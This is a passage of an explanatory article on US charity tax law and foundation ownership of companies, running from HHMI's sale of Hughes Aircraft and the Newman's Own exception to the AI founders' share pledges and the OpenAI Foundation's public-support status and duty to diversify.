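When General Motors agreed to pay $5.2 billion for Hughes Aircraft, the company's net worth in its own accounts was about $1 billion. HHMI would have had to spend $35 million a year based on the accounting value, which it was already doing by 1982, but $182 million based on the sale price, more than three times what it spent in 1983. The company was presumably worth less in earlier years, but HHMI spent so little in the 1970s that it would have fallen short of the requirement at almost any plausible value.

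### A court chooses who controls the company

Hughes died in April 1976 without naming a successor as trustee. In *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), the Delaware Court of Chancery observed that whoever controlled the charity controlled the company.

HHMI's executive committee, made up of Hughes's associates, claimed this power under one sentence in the 1971 bylaws. HHMI had been hurrying to adopt bylaws because it wanted an IRS ruling on its status. New Treasury regulations required a charity like HHMI to ensure that it distributed contributions within five years. Hughes signed a resolution adopting the bylaws on 18 March. On 5 April, one of his lawyers proposed adding a sentence that gave the committee the trustee's powers if there was no trustee. The sentence was in the final text that July, but nobody could say who had told them Hughes approved it.

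Delaware's attorney general sued in 1978. The committee responded by amending HHMI's charter to abolish the position of trustee, which would have left the committee in charge. In January 1984 the court ruled that Hughes had never adopted the sentence and that the amendment was void. The court noted that Hughes had been furious about a similar provision in 1968 and had later forced two committee members to resign. It decided to appoint new trustees itself because the public had an interest in the charity's proper management.

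The attorney general's office and HHMI each chose four trustees, and those eight chose a ninth, according to Brinkley. Bartholomew Dalton, a 30-year-old deputy, was responsible for the state's choices. He searched published lists of rich and influential Americans for people "not intimidated by large sums of money." The new board included Irving Shapiro, a former chairman of the chemical company DuPont, and Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, who became HHMI's first full-time president. The eight trustees appointed by the court could serve for life, HHMI says.

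Delaware officials decided who would control Hughes Aircraft, one of the country's most important weapons makers, in a case about a charity's bylaws. The court had no power to run the company, but the board it appointed started considering a sale within months.

### Why the trustees sold

In January 1985 the trustees told the investment bank Morgan Stanley to prepare either a sale to one buyer or a public share offering. Reports from the time differ on how much choice the trustees had.

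Time's *Hughes for Sale* said IRS rules forced the sale, because the 3.5 percent requirement could have taken up to $100 million from Hughes Aircraft that year. Brinkley also wrote that pressure from the IRS left HHMI with little choice. The Los Angeles Times reported that the IRS case would eventually have led to a sale anyway.

But the same newspaper reported that the trustees themselves cited prudence. They had concluded that they had a legal duty to diversify because HHMI's whole endowment was in one company, and they also wanted more income. Hughes Aircraft put most of its profits into research and development and provided HHMI with about $80 million in 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Aircraft Put Up for Sale*. Analysts expected a diversified portfolio to produce $200 million to $300 million a year.

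The ownership limit could not have required a sale in 1985. Even if the IRS had reclassified HHMI as a private foundation, the transition rules for 1969 holdings would have protected its entire stake until 26 May 1989, because HHMI had owned all of Hughes Aircraft since 1953. HHMI could then have kept half the company for another 15 years.

The spending rules were a more immediate problem. Hughes Aircraft earned $266 million in 1984. With the company valued at the price General Motors paid, the 3.5 percent requirement would have equaled about two-thirds of that profit. The 5 percent payout required of private foundations would have been $260 million, nearly all of it. If the institute had lost its status, the payout rule, rather than the ownership limit, would therefore have made the company very difficult to keep.

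Even so, HHMI had alternatives to a complete sale. Hughes Aircraft could have paid larger dividends by spending less on its own research. The trustees also considered a public offering in which HHMI would keep some shares, and the company had planned for employees to buy up to half the stock. Either plan would have raised cash and let HHMI keep part of its stake.

Tax law required HHMI to find more money for research, and the trustees chose to raise it by selling the whole company. The timing supports the view that the sale was their choice. The tax dispute had gone on for more than a decade without a sale under Hughes and his associates, but the new board decided to sell within a year of taking over. A board concerned only with its tax bill might have hesitated to sell, because a high price would help the IRS argue that HHMI had spent too little in the past.

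### The sale to General Motors

The trustees chose General Motors over Ford and Boeing on 4 June 1985, after nine hours of discussion, and completed the sale on 20 December. General Motors paid in two parts:

- $2.7 billion in cash
- 50 million shares of a new class of General Motors stock, called class H, worth an estimated $2.5 billion

The price was nearly 20 times Hughes Aircraft's annual profit, while many competitors traded at 10 to 15 times theirs. At those multiples, HHMI would have received $2.7 billion to $4 billion. General Motors later thought it had paid too much. In 1988 it sought a partial refund through arbitration, saying it had lost tens of millions of dollars on troubled government contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Asks Partial Refund on Hughes Aircraft Deal* (1988).

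The sale ended HHMI's control of Hughes Aircraft at once but diversified its endowment only gradually. Nearly half the price was in class H stock, whose value depended partly on Hughes Aircraft's profits. General Motors limited the risk by guaranteeing to make up the difference if the shares were below $60 on 31 December 1989, as HHMI's next president, Purnell Choppin, explained to Powledge in *Choppin On Hughes And Its New Ventures*.

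HHMI still owned 99.5 million class H shares in December 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM May Restructure Price Deal on H Stock* (1988). That is about twice the original number, which suggests the stock had split and HHMI had sold hardly any. HHMI was negotiating with General Motors because it needed more income and assets it could sell more easily. A securities filing by HHMI (1994) shows it was still trading General Motors stock in May 1994.

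### The 1987 settlement

The sale of Hughes Aircraft established what the endowment was worth, but it did not settle whether HHMI was a private foundation or what it owed for earlier years. "We're not a private foundation," Fredrickson said in The Scientist's *Donald Fredrickson*, but he wanted the IRS to clarify what a medical research organization could do and whether HHMI owed any penalties. Shapiro told Brinkley that the amount HHMI could theoretically owe "can make your hair turn white." By March 1986 the IRS was auditing every year from 1971 to 1984.

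The two sides settled in the spring of 1987. According to Wernick, HHMI paid the federal government $35 million and agreed to spend $500 million over the next decade on top of the 3.5 percent requirement. Powledge's article from the same year also reports that HHMI had promised the IRS to increase its spending.

The payment to the Treasury was less than 1 percent of the sale price. HHMI also made a larger commitment, to spend an average of $50 million a year on its own charitable work. It remained a medical research organization, and the agreement allowed it to expand into science education.

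### What HHMI gained and gave up

HHMI's operating budget reached $230 million in 1988, compared with the $80 million it had received from Hughes Aircraft four years earlier. It employed 130 lead scientists that year and about 330 by the late 1990s.

HHMI had net assets of $27.6 billion by August 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). Its endowment is diversified across private equity, public equity, real assets, bonds, cash, and funds meant to perform independently of the wider market, but about $16.9 billion of its investments cannot be redeemed within a year. The growth since 1985 does not prove that selling was the more profitable choice, because nobody knows what Hughes Aircraft would have been worth under HHMI.

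The research requirement still shapes HHMI's budget. In the 2025 financial year, HHMI spent $846.5 million on medical research, about 3.1 percent of its year-end investments. Including all its general and administrative costs raises the figure to 3.6 percent. The tax calculation uses its own definitions, but HHMI appears to spend fairly close to the minimum.

In return, HHMI gave up all say over Hughes Aircraft, a power it had hardly used. The Delaware court found that the executive committee had until then accepted the judgments of the company's managers. The company's president, Donald White, told Time, "We haven't had an involved owner." Even with this independence, the company had serious problems, and in 1984 the Pentagon stopped accepting its missiles because of quality defects.

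The trustees had some influence over what happened to the company next. They ruled out breaking it up, and General Motors agreed to keep it as a separate subsidiary under its existing management. After that, General Motors decided the company's future.

Giving up control of a missile maker did little harm to HHMI's charitable work, because the company had contributed only money to medical research. The comparison with OpenAI is weakest here, because the OpenAI Foundation's mission concerns the technology its company develops.

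## Newman's Own: deadlines for donated companies and the 2018 exception

The actor Paul Newman left his food company to a private foundation, which then had to sell most of it by a deadline or face a tax of twice the value of its excess holdings. Newman's Own Foundation could not argue, as Howard Hughes's institute had, that it was a public charity, and it had no protected stake dating from 1969. It won one extension, and in 2018, the year that extension was due to end, Congress changed the law so that the foundation could keep the company.

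Morgan Lewis' *Private Foundations May Now Own Philanthropic Businesses* says Newman's Own has given all its profits to charity since 1982. Bromberger's *Newman's Own Gets a New Life* says the foundation owned all of No Limit, LLC, which produces and sells the Newman's Own foods, and would have had to sell at least 80 percent of it. The original deadline was in 2013, and an extension moved it to 2018.

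A sale at a fair price would have preserved the value held for charity, since the foundation could have invested the proceeds and spent the returns. But a buyer would have had no duty to keep donating the profits, and a brand known for donating them might have been worth less to an ordinary food company.

### Five years to sell a gift or bequest

Section 4943(c)(6) covers changes in ownership, usually gifts and bequests, that leave a foundation with excess holdings. It doesn't apply if the foundation or a disqualified person (an insider such as a major donor) bought the shares. For five years, the law treats the foundation's stake as if a disqualified person owned it, as it did with holdings from 1969, so the foundation owes no tax on the excess.

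Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a foundation receives a bequest of 60 percent of a company whose other shareholders have no connection to the foundation. It owes no tax if it reduces its stake to 20 percent by 1 March 2032. But if it buys another 5 percent in 2028, those shares are excess immediately, because the inherited stake already uses up the 20 percent it is allowed to hold.

The grace period does not cover an excess that the foundation already had. If a foundation holds 25 percent of a company, 5 percentage points more than it may keep, and then receives a gift of another 10 percent, it gets five years to deal with the gift but still owes tax on the original excess.

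For a bequest, the five-year period starts when the estate distributes the shares, not when the donor dies. It is harder to say whether the period also starts when a public charity becomes a private foundation, and the answer is important for the OpenAI Foundation.

### A second five years

Congress added section 4943(c)(7) in 1984 for foundations that cannot sell in time. It lets the IRS grant another five years if the gift or bequest was unusually large and consisted of diverse businesses or of holdings with a complex corporate structure. GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code* sets out these further conditions:

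- The foundation made diligent efforts to sell during the first five years.
- The size and complexity or diversity of the holdings made a sale impossible, except at a price well below market value.
- Before the first five years ended, the foundation sent the IRS a plan for disposing of all the excess. It also sent the plan to the state attorney general, or another responsible state official, and passed any reply on to the IRS.
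- The IRS decides that the foundation can reasonably be expected to carry out the plan in the extra time.

The IRS applied these conditions in a letter written in July 2025 and published that December, which Rutgers' *Foundation Granted Additional Time to Sell Excess Business Holdings* (2025) reproduces. A foundation had inherited stock in a company that owned a hotel. The company had worked with several brokers and held advanced talks with potential buyers, but had not completed a sale. The foundation planned to sell the hotel through a broker and dissolve the company. The IRS gave the foundation five more years.

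The decision looks generous. The law allows an extension only if the size and complexity or diversity of the holdings prevented a sale, but the foundation blamed a weak local property market and rising interest rates, which can delay the sale of even simple assets. The IRS accepted the foundation's description of the hotel as large and complex without checking it. The letter is not a precedent, but it suggests that a foundation with a record of real attempts to sell has a fair chance of an extension.

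Even with the extension, a foundation gets at most ten years. A foundation that wants to keep a company permanently needs an exception.

### The 2018 exception

President Trump signed the Philanthropic Enterprise Act on 9 February 2018 as part of a larger budget law, according to Loeb & Loeb (2018). Newman's Own Foundation had campaigned for it for years. The act created section 4943(g), which lets a private foundation own a whole business if it meets conditions on ownership, profits and independence. The exception applies to tax years beginning after 31 December 2017.

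The foundation must hold all the voting stock throughout the year and must not have acquired any of its interests in the business by purchase. Within 120 days after the end of the tax year, the business must pay the foundation an amount equal to its net operating income. Net operating income is gross income minus the deductible costs of producing it, income tax, and a reasonable reserve for working capital and other business needs.

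A company with $100 million of income, $80 million of costs and a $4 million tax bill would have $16 million left. If it reasonably set aside $3 million as a reserve, it would owe the foundation $13 million. The law doesn't specify the size of the reserve, so a company can keep some money to grow, but it has to be able to justify the amount.

Independent operation has three parts:

- No substantial contributor to the foundation, or relative of one, may be a director, officer, trustee, manager, employee or contractor of the business.
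- A majority of the foundation's board must be people who are neither directors or officers of the business nor relatives of a substantial contributor.
- The business may not have any loan outstanding to a substantial contributor or a relative.

These conditions address two of the Treasury's complaints from 1965, that families used foundations to keep control of their companies and that the companies paid charity very little. They do less to address the concern that running a business distracts a foundation's board from charity. As sole shareholder, the foundation can still appoint the company's directors, and Bromberger points out that it can also reserve the right to veto a merger or a sale of assets.

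A minority stake in a company with outside investors would fare badly:

| Condition | Result for a minority stake |
|---|---|
| All the voting stock | Fails, because other shareholders have votes. |
| No purchased interests | Passes if every share came as a gift or bequest. Buying even one share breaks the condition. |
| All net operating income to the foundation | Fails in practice if the company is profitable, because the other owners would have to give up their share of the profits. |
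| Independent operation | Can pass, but not if a founder who gave the shares still works at the company. |

Outside investors could in theory hold nonvoting shares, since the ownership condition covers only voting stock, but the profit condition makes this unattractive. If a foundation owned all the voting stock but only 30 percent of the company's value, the company would still have to pay it an amount equal to the whole year's net operating income. Investors holding the other 70 percent could gain if the company's value rose, but they would have little reason to expect dividends. Lenders are easier to accommodate, because interest is normally a deductible cost.

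Lawyers disagree about how many foundations will use the exception. Bromberger expected a growing number to take over profitable businesses. Adler & Colvin's *Excess Business Holdings* (2018) describes it as unlikely to suit many family foundations, but as an option for owners who do not want relatives to control the foundation or take part in the business. Fox and Headley, in *Newman's Own Exception to Excess Business Holdings Rule*, conclude that foundations other than Newman's Own might be unable to meet its conditions. The text of the exception supports the skeptics, because many family firms employ a relative of the founder, and one such employee is enough to lose the exception for the year.

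### The 2006 extension to other charities

Congress also barred donor-advised funds from using the exception, along with the supporting organizations that have been subject to section 4943 since 2006. Charitable trusts and trusts that divide their benefits between charities and individuals cannot use it either.

The law firm Seyfarth explains that the extension applied the original aim of stopping owners from keeping control of a business they had given away to these charities too. Until then, an owner could give shares to a donor-advised fund or a loosely supervised supporting organization, neither of which counted as a private foundation, and keep a good deal of influence over the charity.

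Section 4943(e) treats each donor-advised fund as a private foundation when applying the ownership limit. The fund's disqualified persons are its donors and the advisers they appoint, their families, and entities in which these people together hold more than 35 percent. The public charity that administers the fund does not itself become a private foundation.

Section 4943(f) does the same for some supporting organizations, mainly Type III organizations, which operate "in connection with" the charities they support but not under their control. A Type III organization is exempt if it is functionally integrated, which broadly means that it carries out the supported charities' own work instead of just giving them money. Type II organizations, which share control or supervision with the charities they support, are covered only if they accept gifts from people who control a supported charity or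 from those people's relatives or companies.

The list of insiders is wider for these organizations than for an ordinary private foundation. It includes anyone who could have exercised substantial influence over the organization in the previous five years. But the IRS can exempt a holding that is consistent with the organization's charitable purpose. Congress also exempted stakes that a Type III organization has held since November 2005 for the benefit of the community at the direction of a state attorney general or similar official.

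### Stock pledged by AI founders

The deadlines may soon matter for some very large gifts. The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The pledged stock was worth $112 billion at the price in the company's November 2026 share offering (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year before they can transfer all their shares. They could give to charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

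A university, hospital or publicly supported charity could keep the shares indefinitely. A private foundation, donor-advised fund or covered supporting organization would have five years to sell anything above its limit. Section 4943 does not apply to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds another 5 percent of the company, because the fund is not a charity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that it is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns.

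The 2 percent rule for small stakes would probably exempt the recipient in most cases. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million shares. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are 5 percent of the fully diluted total, which implies a total of about 16.9 billion. If one founder gave the full 80 percent of those shares to one foundation, the foundation would own about 1.1 percent of the company and probably have a smaller percentage of the votes.

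If all seven founders gave to the same foundation, however, it would own about 8 percent of the company, too much for the 2 percent rule, and the founders' own votes would count against its allowance. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company the founders own, with 50.1 percent of the votes for every director whom Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not elect. The trust elects a majority of the board. If it chose four of seven directors, the special share would carry 50.1 percent of three-sevenths, or 21.5 percent, of the voting stock. That alone would reduce the normal allowance to zero, and the foundation would have five years to sell down to 2 percent.

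The foundation would have a good argument for the higher 35 percent limit, because the trust is an outsider that can elect most of the directors. But the founders could avoid the question by giving to separate, unrelated foundations.

OpenAI's founders have less stock to give. Chief executive Sam Altman owns no direct stake, and president Greg Brockman owns just under 3 percent, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026), a Chinese report on the Forbes rich list. Altman promised in 2024 to give away more than half of his fortune, according to Pollard's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins the ranks of Warren Buffett* (2024).

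If Brockman gave his whole stake to one foundation, the stake would be too large for the 2 percent rule, but the foundation would probably still face no deadline to sell it. Only the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock carries the power to appoint OpenAI's directors, so section 4943 would treat Brockman's shares as nonvoting. The recipient foundation could keep them all unless its disqualified persons held more than 20 percent of the votes.

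Members of Congress who criticized such gifts in 2026 were concerned about lost tax revenue, particularly the tax on the shares' gain in value. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* cites the tax scholar Ellen Aprill, who explains that donors benefit twice. If a founder sold shares that cost almost nothing and are now worth $100 million, nearly the whole amount would be a taxable gain. A founder who instead gives the shares to charity after the company goes public avoids that tax and can also deduct the full $100 million from other income, within annual limits.

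A deadline to sell would not recover that money. The donor has both benefits as soon as the gift is complete, and a private foundation that later sells the shares pays only 1.39 percent tax on its gain.

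## The OpenAI Foundation today: why the limits do not apply, and how that could change

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity despite its name, so neither the ownership limit in section 4943 nor the rule on jeopardizing investments in section 4944 applies to it. But unlike Hershey's school, it has to keep passing the public support test.

The Foundation easily passed the public support test in 2024, when 86.75 percent of its support counted as public, but that calculation covered less than $9 million in support over five years. By the end of 2025, its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion. If it sold a small fraction of that stake and bought bonds, the bond interest alone could make it fail the test and become a private foundation.

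### What the Foundation owns

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. The Foundation has three kinds of interest in it:

| Interest | What it gives the Foundation | Value on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
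| Common stock | About 26 percent of the company in October 2025 | $140.2 billion |
| Warrant | More shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years | $26.8 billion |
| Class N stock | The sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors | No separate figure |

The values come from the charity's 2025 tax return, obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation's assets, up from about $14 million a year earlier, made it the largest US charity, ahead of Harvard, Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation.

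The common stock is the same kind that OpenAI's other investors own. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent when the restructuring closed, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation's 26 percent was then worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. A tenfold rise in the share price would therefore value the company at about $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. The further the share price is above the target when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation receives.

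The Foundation's Class N stock lets it appoint and remove directors whatever the other shareholders want. The other shareholders can also remove directors, but they cannot choose the replacements. They need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy campaign critical of the restructuring.

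The Foundation's percentage of the common stock has probably fallen since October 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that if all of it went into new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion. Existing shareholders would have kept 730/852 of their previous percentages, and the Foundation previously had 26 percent. If the new investors bought some shares from existing holders instead, its stake would be somewhat larger.

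### How the public support test works

The Foundation qualifies under section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the tax code, which covers charities that normally receive a substantial part of their support from the public or the government. Each year, such a charity divides its public support by its total support over the current year and the previous four.

Total support includes all gifts and grants, along with interest, dividends, rents, royalties and net income from unrelated businesses. Public support includes the gifts and grants, but the amount counted from each private donor is capped at 2 percent of the charity's total support. If a charity has total support of $10 million, including $3 million from one private donor, only $200,000 of that gift counts as public support, but the full $3 million stays in the total. The cap does not apply to gifts from government bodies or other publicly supported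 charities.

The calculation leaves out gains from selling capital assets, such as shares, and "unusual grants," which are large, unexpected gifts that would otherwise distort the result.

A charity passes automatically if at least one-third of its total support is public. If the share is between 10 percent and one-third, it can still pass a facts-and-circumstances test. To do so, it must show that it is set up to attract public or government support continuously. The IRS also considers how close the charity is to one-third, how many people support it, whether its board represents the community, and whether the public uses its services.

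### The 2024 calculation

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which chief executive Sam Altman signed in November 2025, reports these figures:

| Year | Gifts and grants received | Interest and similar income |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $96,633 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $8,662 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $42,874 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $340,089 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $686,838 |
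| Total | $7,693,730 | $1,175,096 |

The charity treated all $7,693,730 of gifts as public support, which made up 86.75 percent of its total support of $8,868,826. That share was down from 98.78 percent the previous year because the charity earned far more from its savings in 2024 than it received in gifts.

The result depends heavily on who gave the money. The cap, two percent of total support, was about $177,000, and the charity reported that no private donor's gifts exceeded it. For that to be true of the $5 million it received in 2023, either at least 29 private donors contributed or much of the money came from government bodies or publicly supported charities. The support schedule does not name the donors. If one private donor had given all the money in 2020 and another had given all of it in 2023, the two big years, the result would have been about 4 percent, which would fail both tests.

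### How the new shares count

News reports on the 2025 return give the value of the Foundation's new shares, but not its public support percentage or how the Foundation treated the shares in calculating it. That treatment could determine the percentage. If the shares were a gift from a single private source, they would add about $130 billion to total support, but the cap would let only 2 percent of the total count as public, so the percentage would be about 2 percent.

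The shares were probably not a gift. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled the business and had a right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. It gave up those profit rights and much of its control, and received ordinary shares and a warrant. That looks like an exchange of assets rather than a contribution, and any gain would normally be a capital gain, which the test ignores. The 2024 balance sheet doesn't settle the question, because it recorded no investments in securities even though the nonprofit already controlled one of the world's most valuable private companies.

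Cash from OpenAI Group is a more immediate risk. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million in grants that year, so it may have needed money from another source. If OpenAI Group had donated $40 million that year and the Foundation had received no other new support, its public support fraction would have been about 13 percent, too low for the one-third test and just high enough to keep the 10 percent test available. A donation of $100 million would have lowered it to under 7 percent.

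The Foundation's need for cash has since grown. In the eight months to December 2026, it approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the New York Times article. The effect on the Foundation's status depends on how it gets the money. A donation from the company counts almost entirely against that status, and a dividend counts in full. A dividend of just 0.01 percent of the stake's value at the end of 2025 would be $14 million. Money from selling shares does no harm at first, because the gain is excluded from the calculation.

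### The debate over its current status

The nonprofit's change of name in 2025 led some commentators to speculate that it had become a private foundation. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation* that it still qualifies as a public charity. The paper also examines what would follow if it were a private foundation, and criticizes some of the rules that now apply to both kinds of charity.

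The 2024 return supports that conclusion, at least for 2025. A charity that passes the public support test in one year also qualifies for the next, so the Foundation's pass in 2024 meant it qualified throughout 2025, regardless of how it treated the new shares. To qualify for 2026, it must pass in either 2025 or 2026.

Some critics question whether OpenAI deserves to be tax-exempt at all. Experts and advocates told CalMatters that details of the restructuring could revive worries that OpenAI is misusing charitable tax exemptions (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Failing the public support test is a different matter, because a charity can fail it without doing anything wrong and remains tax-exempt as a private foundation. OpenAI's position has been that it planned to be a public charity from the start, and its letter to California's attorney general says its founders believed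 this would be the most effective way to pursue its mission (OpenAI, 2025).

### Why selling shares could end public-charity status

The one-third test allows two dollars of investment income for each dollar of public support, and the 10 percent test allows nine. With the $7,693,730 of public support in the 2024 calculation, the Foundation would fail the one-third test if its investment income over five years exceeded about $15.4 million, and the 10 percent test if it exceeded about $69.2 million.

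These amounts are tiny for a charity of this size. One billion dollars of bonds paying 4 percent would earn $40 million a year, enough to exceed the first limit within five months and the second within two years. Even $77 million of such bonds, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the value of the Foundation's common stock, would earn about $15.4 million over five years.

The same billion dollars left in OpenAI shares produces no income that counts under the test, provided the company pays no dividends. The test therefore makes it easier for the Foundation to keep all its wealth in one fast-growing company than to put some of it in safe bonds. Counting investment income makes sense given that Congress wanted to distinguish charities that depend on the public from those living off an endowment. But it has an odd result for the Foundation, which already has an endowment far larger than its public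 support and could lose its status by moving some of that endowment into safer investments.

Diversifying would do less damage if the Foundation put the $1 billion into a broad range of shares that paid 1 percent in dividends. It would then receive $50 million over five years, which is too much for the one-third test but within the limit for the 10 percent test.

### When the Foundation would lose its status

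A charity that passes the test one year keeps its status the next year even if it then fails, so it normally becomes a private foundation only in the second consecutive year that it fails. A sale may therefore not affect its status until a year or two later.

Suppose the Foundation sells $1 billion of shares at the start of 2027 and buys bonds that pay 4 percent. For simplicity, assume that it receives no gifts and has no other investment income after 2024.

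| Tax year | Years counted | Public support | Total support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2022–2026 | $5.03 million | $6.10 million | 82.5% |
| 2027 | 2023–2027 | $5.03 million | $46.05 million | 10.9% |
| 2028 | 2024–2028 | $4,433 | $80.69 million | Under 0.01% |
| 2029 | 2025–2029 | $0 | $120 million | 0% |

The Foundation would still be a public charity in 2027 because it passed in 2026. If it also met the facts-and-circumstances test in 2027, it would keep its status through 2028 and become a private foundation in 2029. Otherwise it would become one in 2028.

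The sharp fall in 2028 comes partly from the bonds and partly because the $5 million from 2023 stops counting that year. Without new gifts, the Foundation would fail the test in 2028 even if it never sold a share, because the modest interest it earned in 2024 far exceeded that year's gifts. Its status therefore depends on raising new money from outside, whether or not it diversifies.

### Ways to keep public-charity status

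The simplest method is to spend the proceeds of each sale quickly. The gain on the sale doesn't count, and money that goes straight to grantees earns no interest. The Foundation could then sell shares to meet its commitment to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, which the chair of OpenAI's board announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Timing would still matter, since $1 billion held for three months at 4 percent earns $10 million. Selling shares to make grants also does little to diversify the remaining assets. Lilly Endowment has done this for years, and about 94 percent of its investments are still in one company.

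The Foundation could also reinvest in assets that grow in value but pay little or no income, such as shares in other companies that don't pay dividends. Such a portfolio would carry less risk than its current holdings but more than a mix that included bonds.

Raising more public support would also work, but the Foundation would need very large amounts. To hold $1 billion of 4 percent bonds for five years and pass the one-third test, it would need $100 million of public support. If it sold all its common stock at the 2025 value and bought a portfolio that paid 2 percent a year, it would need about $7 billion over five years. Even the 10 percent test would require nearly $1.6 billion in that case. Because of the cap, a few rich donors could not supply this unless the money came through government bodies or publicly supported charities.

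The Foundation would also have trouble with the facts-and-circumstances test. It reported no fundraising expenses in 2024, which is poor evidence of a continuous effort to attract public support. The IRS is more lenient when a charity's percentage is low because of income from an endowment that the public or the government originally funded, but the Foundation's endowment came from the restructuring of a company it controlled.

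The exclusion for unusual grants would help only with large gifts. EY (2025) describes a ruling in which the IRS let a charity exclude one. The IRS relied on four facts in particular:

- The donor was not an insider.
- The charity paid its running costs mainly from public support.
- It could reasonably expect to keep attracting such support.
- It had passed the one-third test before the gift without excluding anything.

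In a 2026 ruling, the IRS allowed another charity to exclude a large cash grant, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Determining Unusual Grant Exclusion for Public Support* (2026). The Foundation would struggle to show the second and third points, since it received only $4,433 in gifts in 2024. And excluding a gift does not exclude the interest the charity later earns on it.

Finally, the Foundation could try to qualify as another kind of public charity. The test for charities that charge for their services, in section 509(a)(2), would not help because it limits investment income to one-third of support. The Foundation also could not easily become a medical research organization like Howard Hughes's institute, because it pays for work on diseases instead of conducting research itself. Bret Taylor, the Foundation's chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the nonprofit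 is "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization," according to Not For Private Gain. The Foundation could qualify as a supporting organization if it worked solely to benefit other public charities, but it would have to give them a formal role in its affairs, and some supporting organizations are also subject to the ownership limit.

### The duty to diversify in California and Delaware

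State law could require the Foundation to diversify even while it remains a public charity. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation based in California, and both states have adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a 2006 model law on how charities manage their money. It applies to charitable corporations much as the Prudent Investor Act applies to trusts such as Hershey's.

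Under the model act, a charity must diversify an investment fund unless it reasonably determines that special circumstances mean the fund will serve its purposes better undiversified. The charity must also decide within a reasonable time whether to keep or sell any property it receives. The Foundation received its shares in October 2025, so its board should by now have made a considered decision about them rather than keeping them by default.

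The act does not cover program-related assets, such as a museum's paintings, which a charity holds mainly to accomplish a charitable purpose rather than as an investment. Class N stock fits this description well because its purpose is to let the Foundation direct the company toward the mission.

The common stock is harder to classify. When Taylor announced the restructuring, he wrote that the stake will be worth more as OpenAI succeeds and that the nonprofit will use it to fund its philanthropic work, which describes an investment. The Foundation could reply that the shares also help to protect its control, since other shareholders need two-thirds of the vote to remove a director. But if Class N stock already provides most of the control, it is difficult to argue that the Foundation holds more than $140 billion of common stock mainly to protect that control. The duty to diversify therefore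 probably applies to the common stock.

Several special circumstances might still justify keeping the OpenAI shares. Under the model act, charities must consider an asset's special relationship to their purposes, and few assets are as closely related to a charity's mission as OpenAI shares are to the Foundation's. They must also consider tax consequences, so the board could cite the risk that income from new investments would end the Foundation's public-charity status. That risk is a good reason to avoid bonds, but it only weakly supports avoiding every other company's shares.

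A more practical argument is that shares in a private company are hard to sell in large amounts, though this will be less of an obstacle if OpenAI goes public. The company filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy, and its chief financial officer told employees in August that it would be public in 2027 or sooner. Even then, the Foundation could reasonably sell over several years to avoid depressing the price.

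The board's belief that OpenAI will keep growing would be a poor reason by itself to keep all the shares, because most owners of a concentrated holding believe something similar. The board also has a conflict of interest. In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, and large sales by the Foundation, its controlling shareholder, could embarrass the company or hurt its share price. Courts generally give charity directors wide latitude on investments, but a decision to keep everything would be easier to defend if directors without ties to the company had made it.

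The two states' attorneys general would do most of the enforcement. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity" (WGMD, *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*). Outside groups can apply pressure but usually cannot enforce the duty themselves.

### What the attorney general agreements mean for selling shares

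California and Delaware each set conditions before they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with the nonprofit, dated the day before the restructuring closed. Delaware set out similar terms in a statement of no objection. None of the conditions in Not For Private Gain's point-by-point account requires the Foundation to sell common stock or to keep any particular amount of it.

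The conditions protect the Class N stock much more closely. The Foundation must retain control of OpenAI Group through these shares, and the company needs its written approval before it can do any of the following:

- issue more Class N stock
- create another class of stock that votes for directors
- amend its charter to the detriment of the Class N holder
- change its mission
- sell or merge material assets
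- amend its governance guidelines

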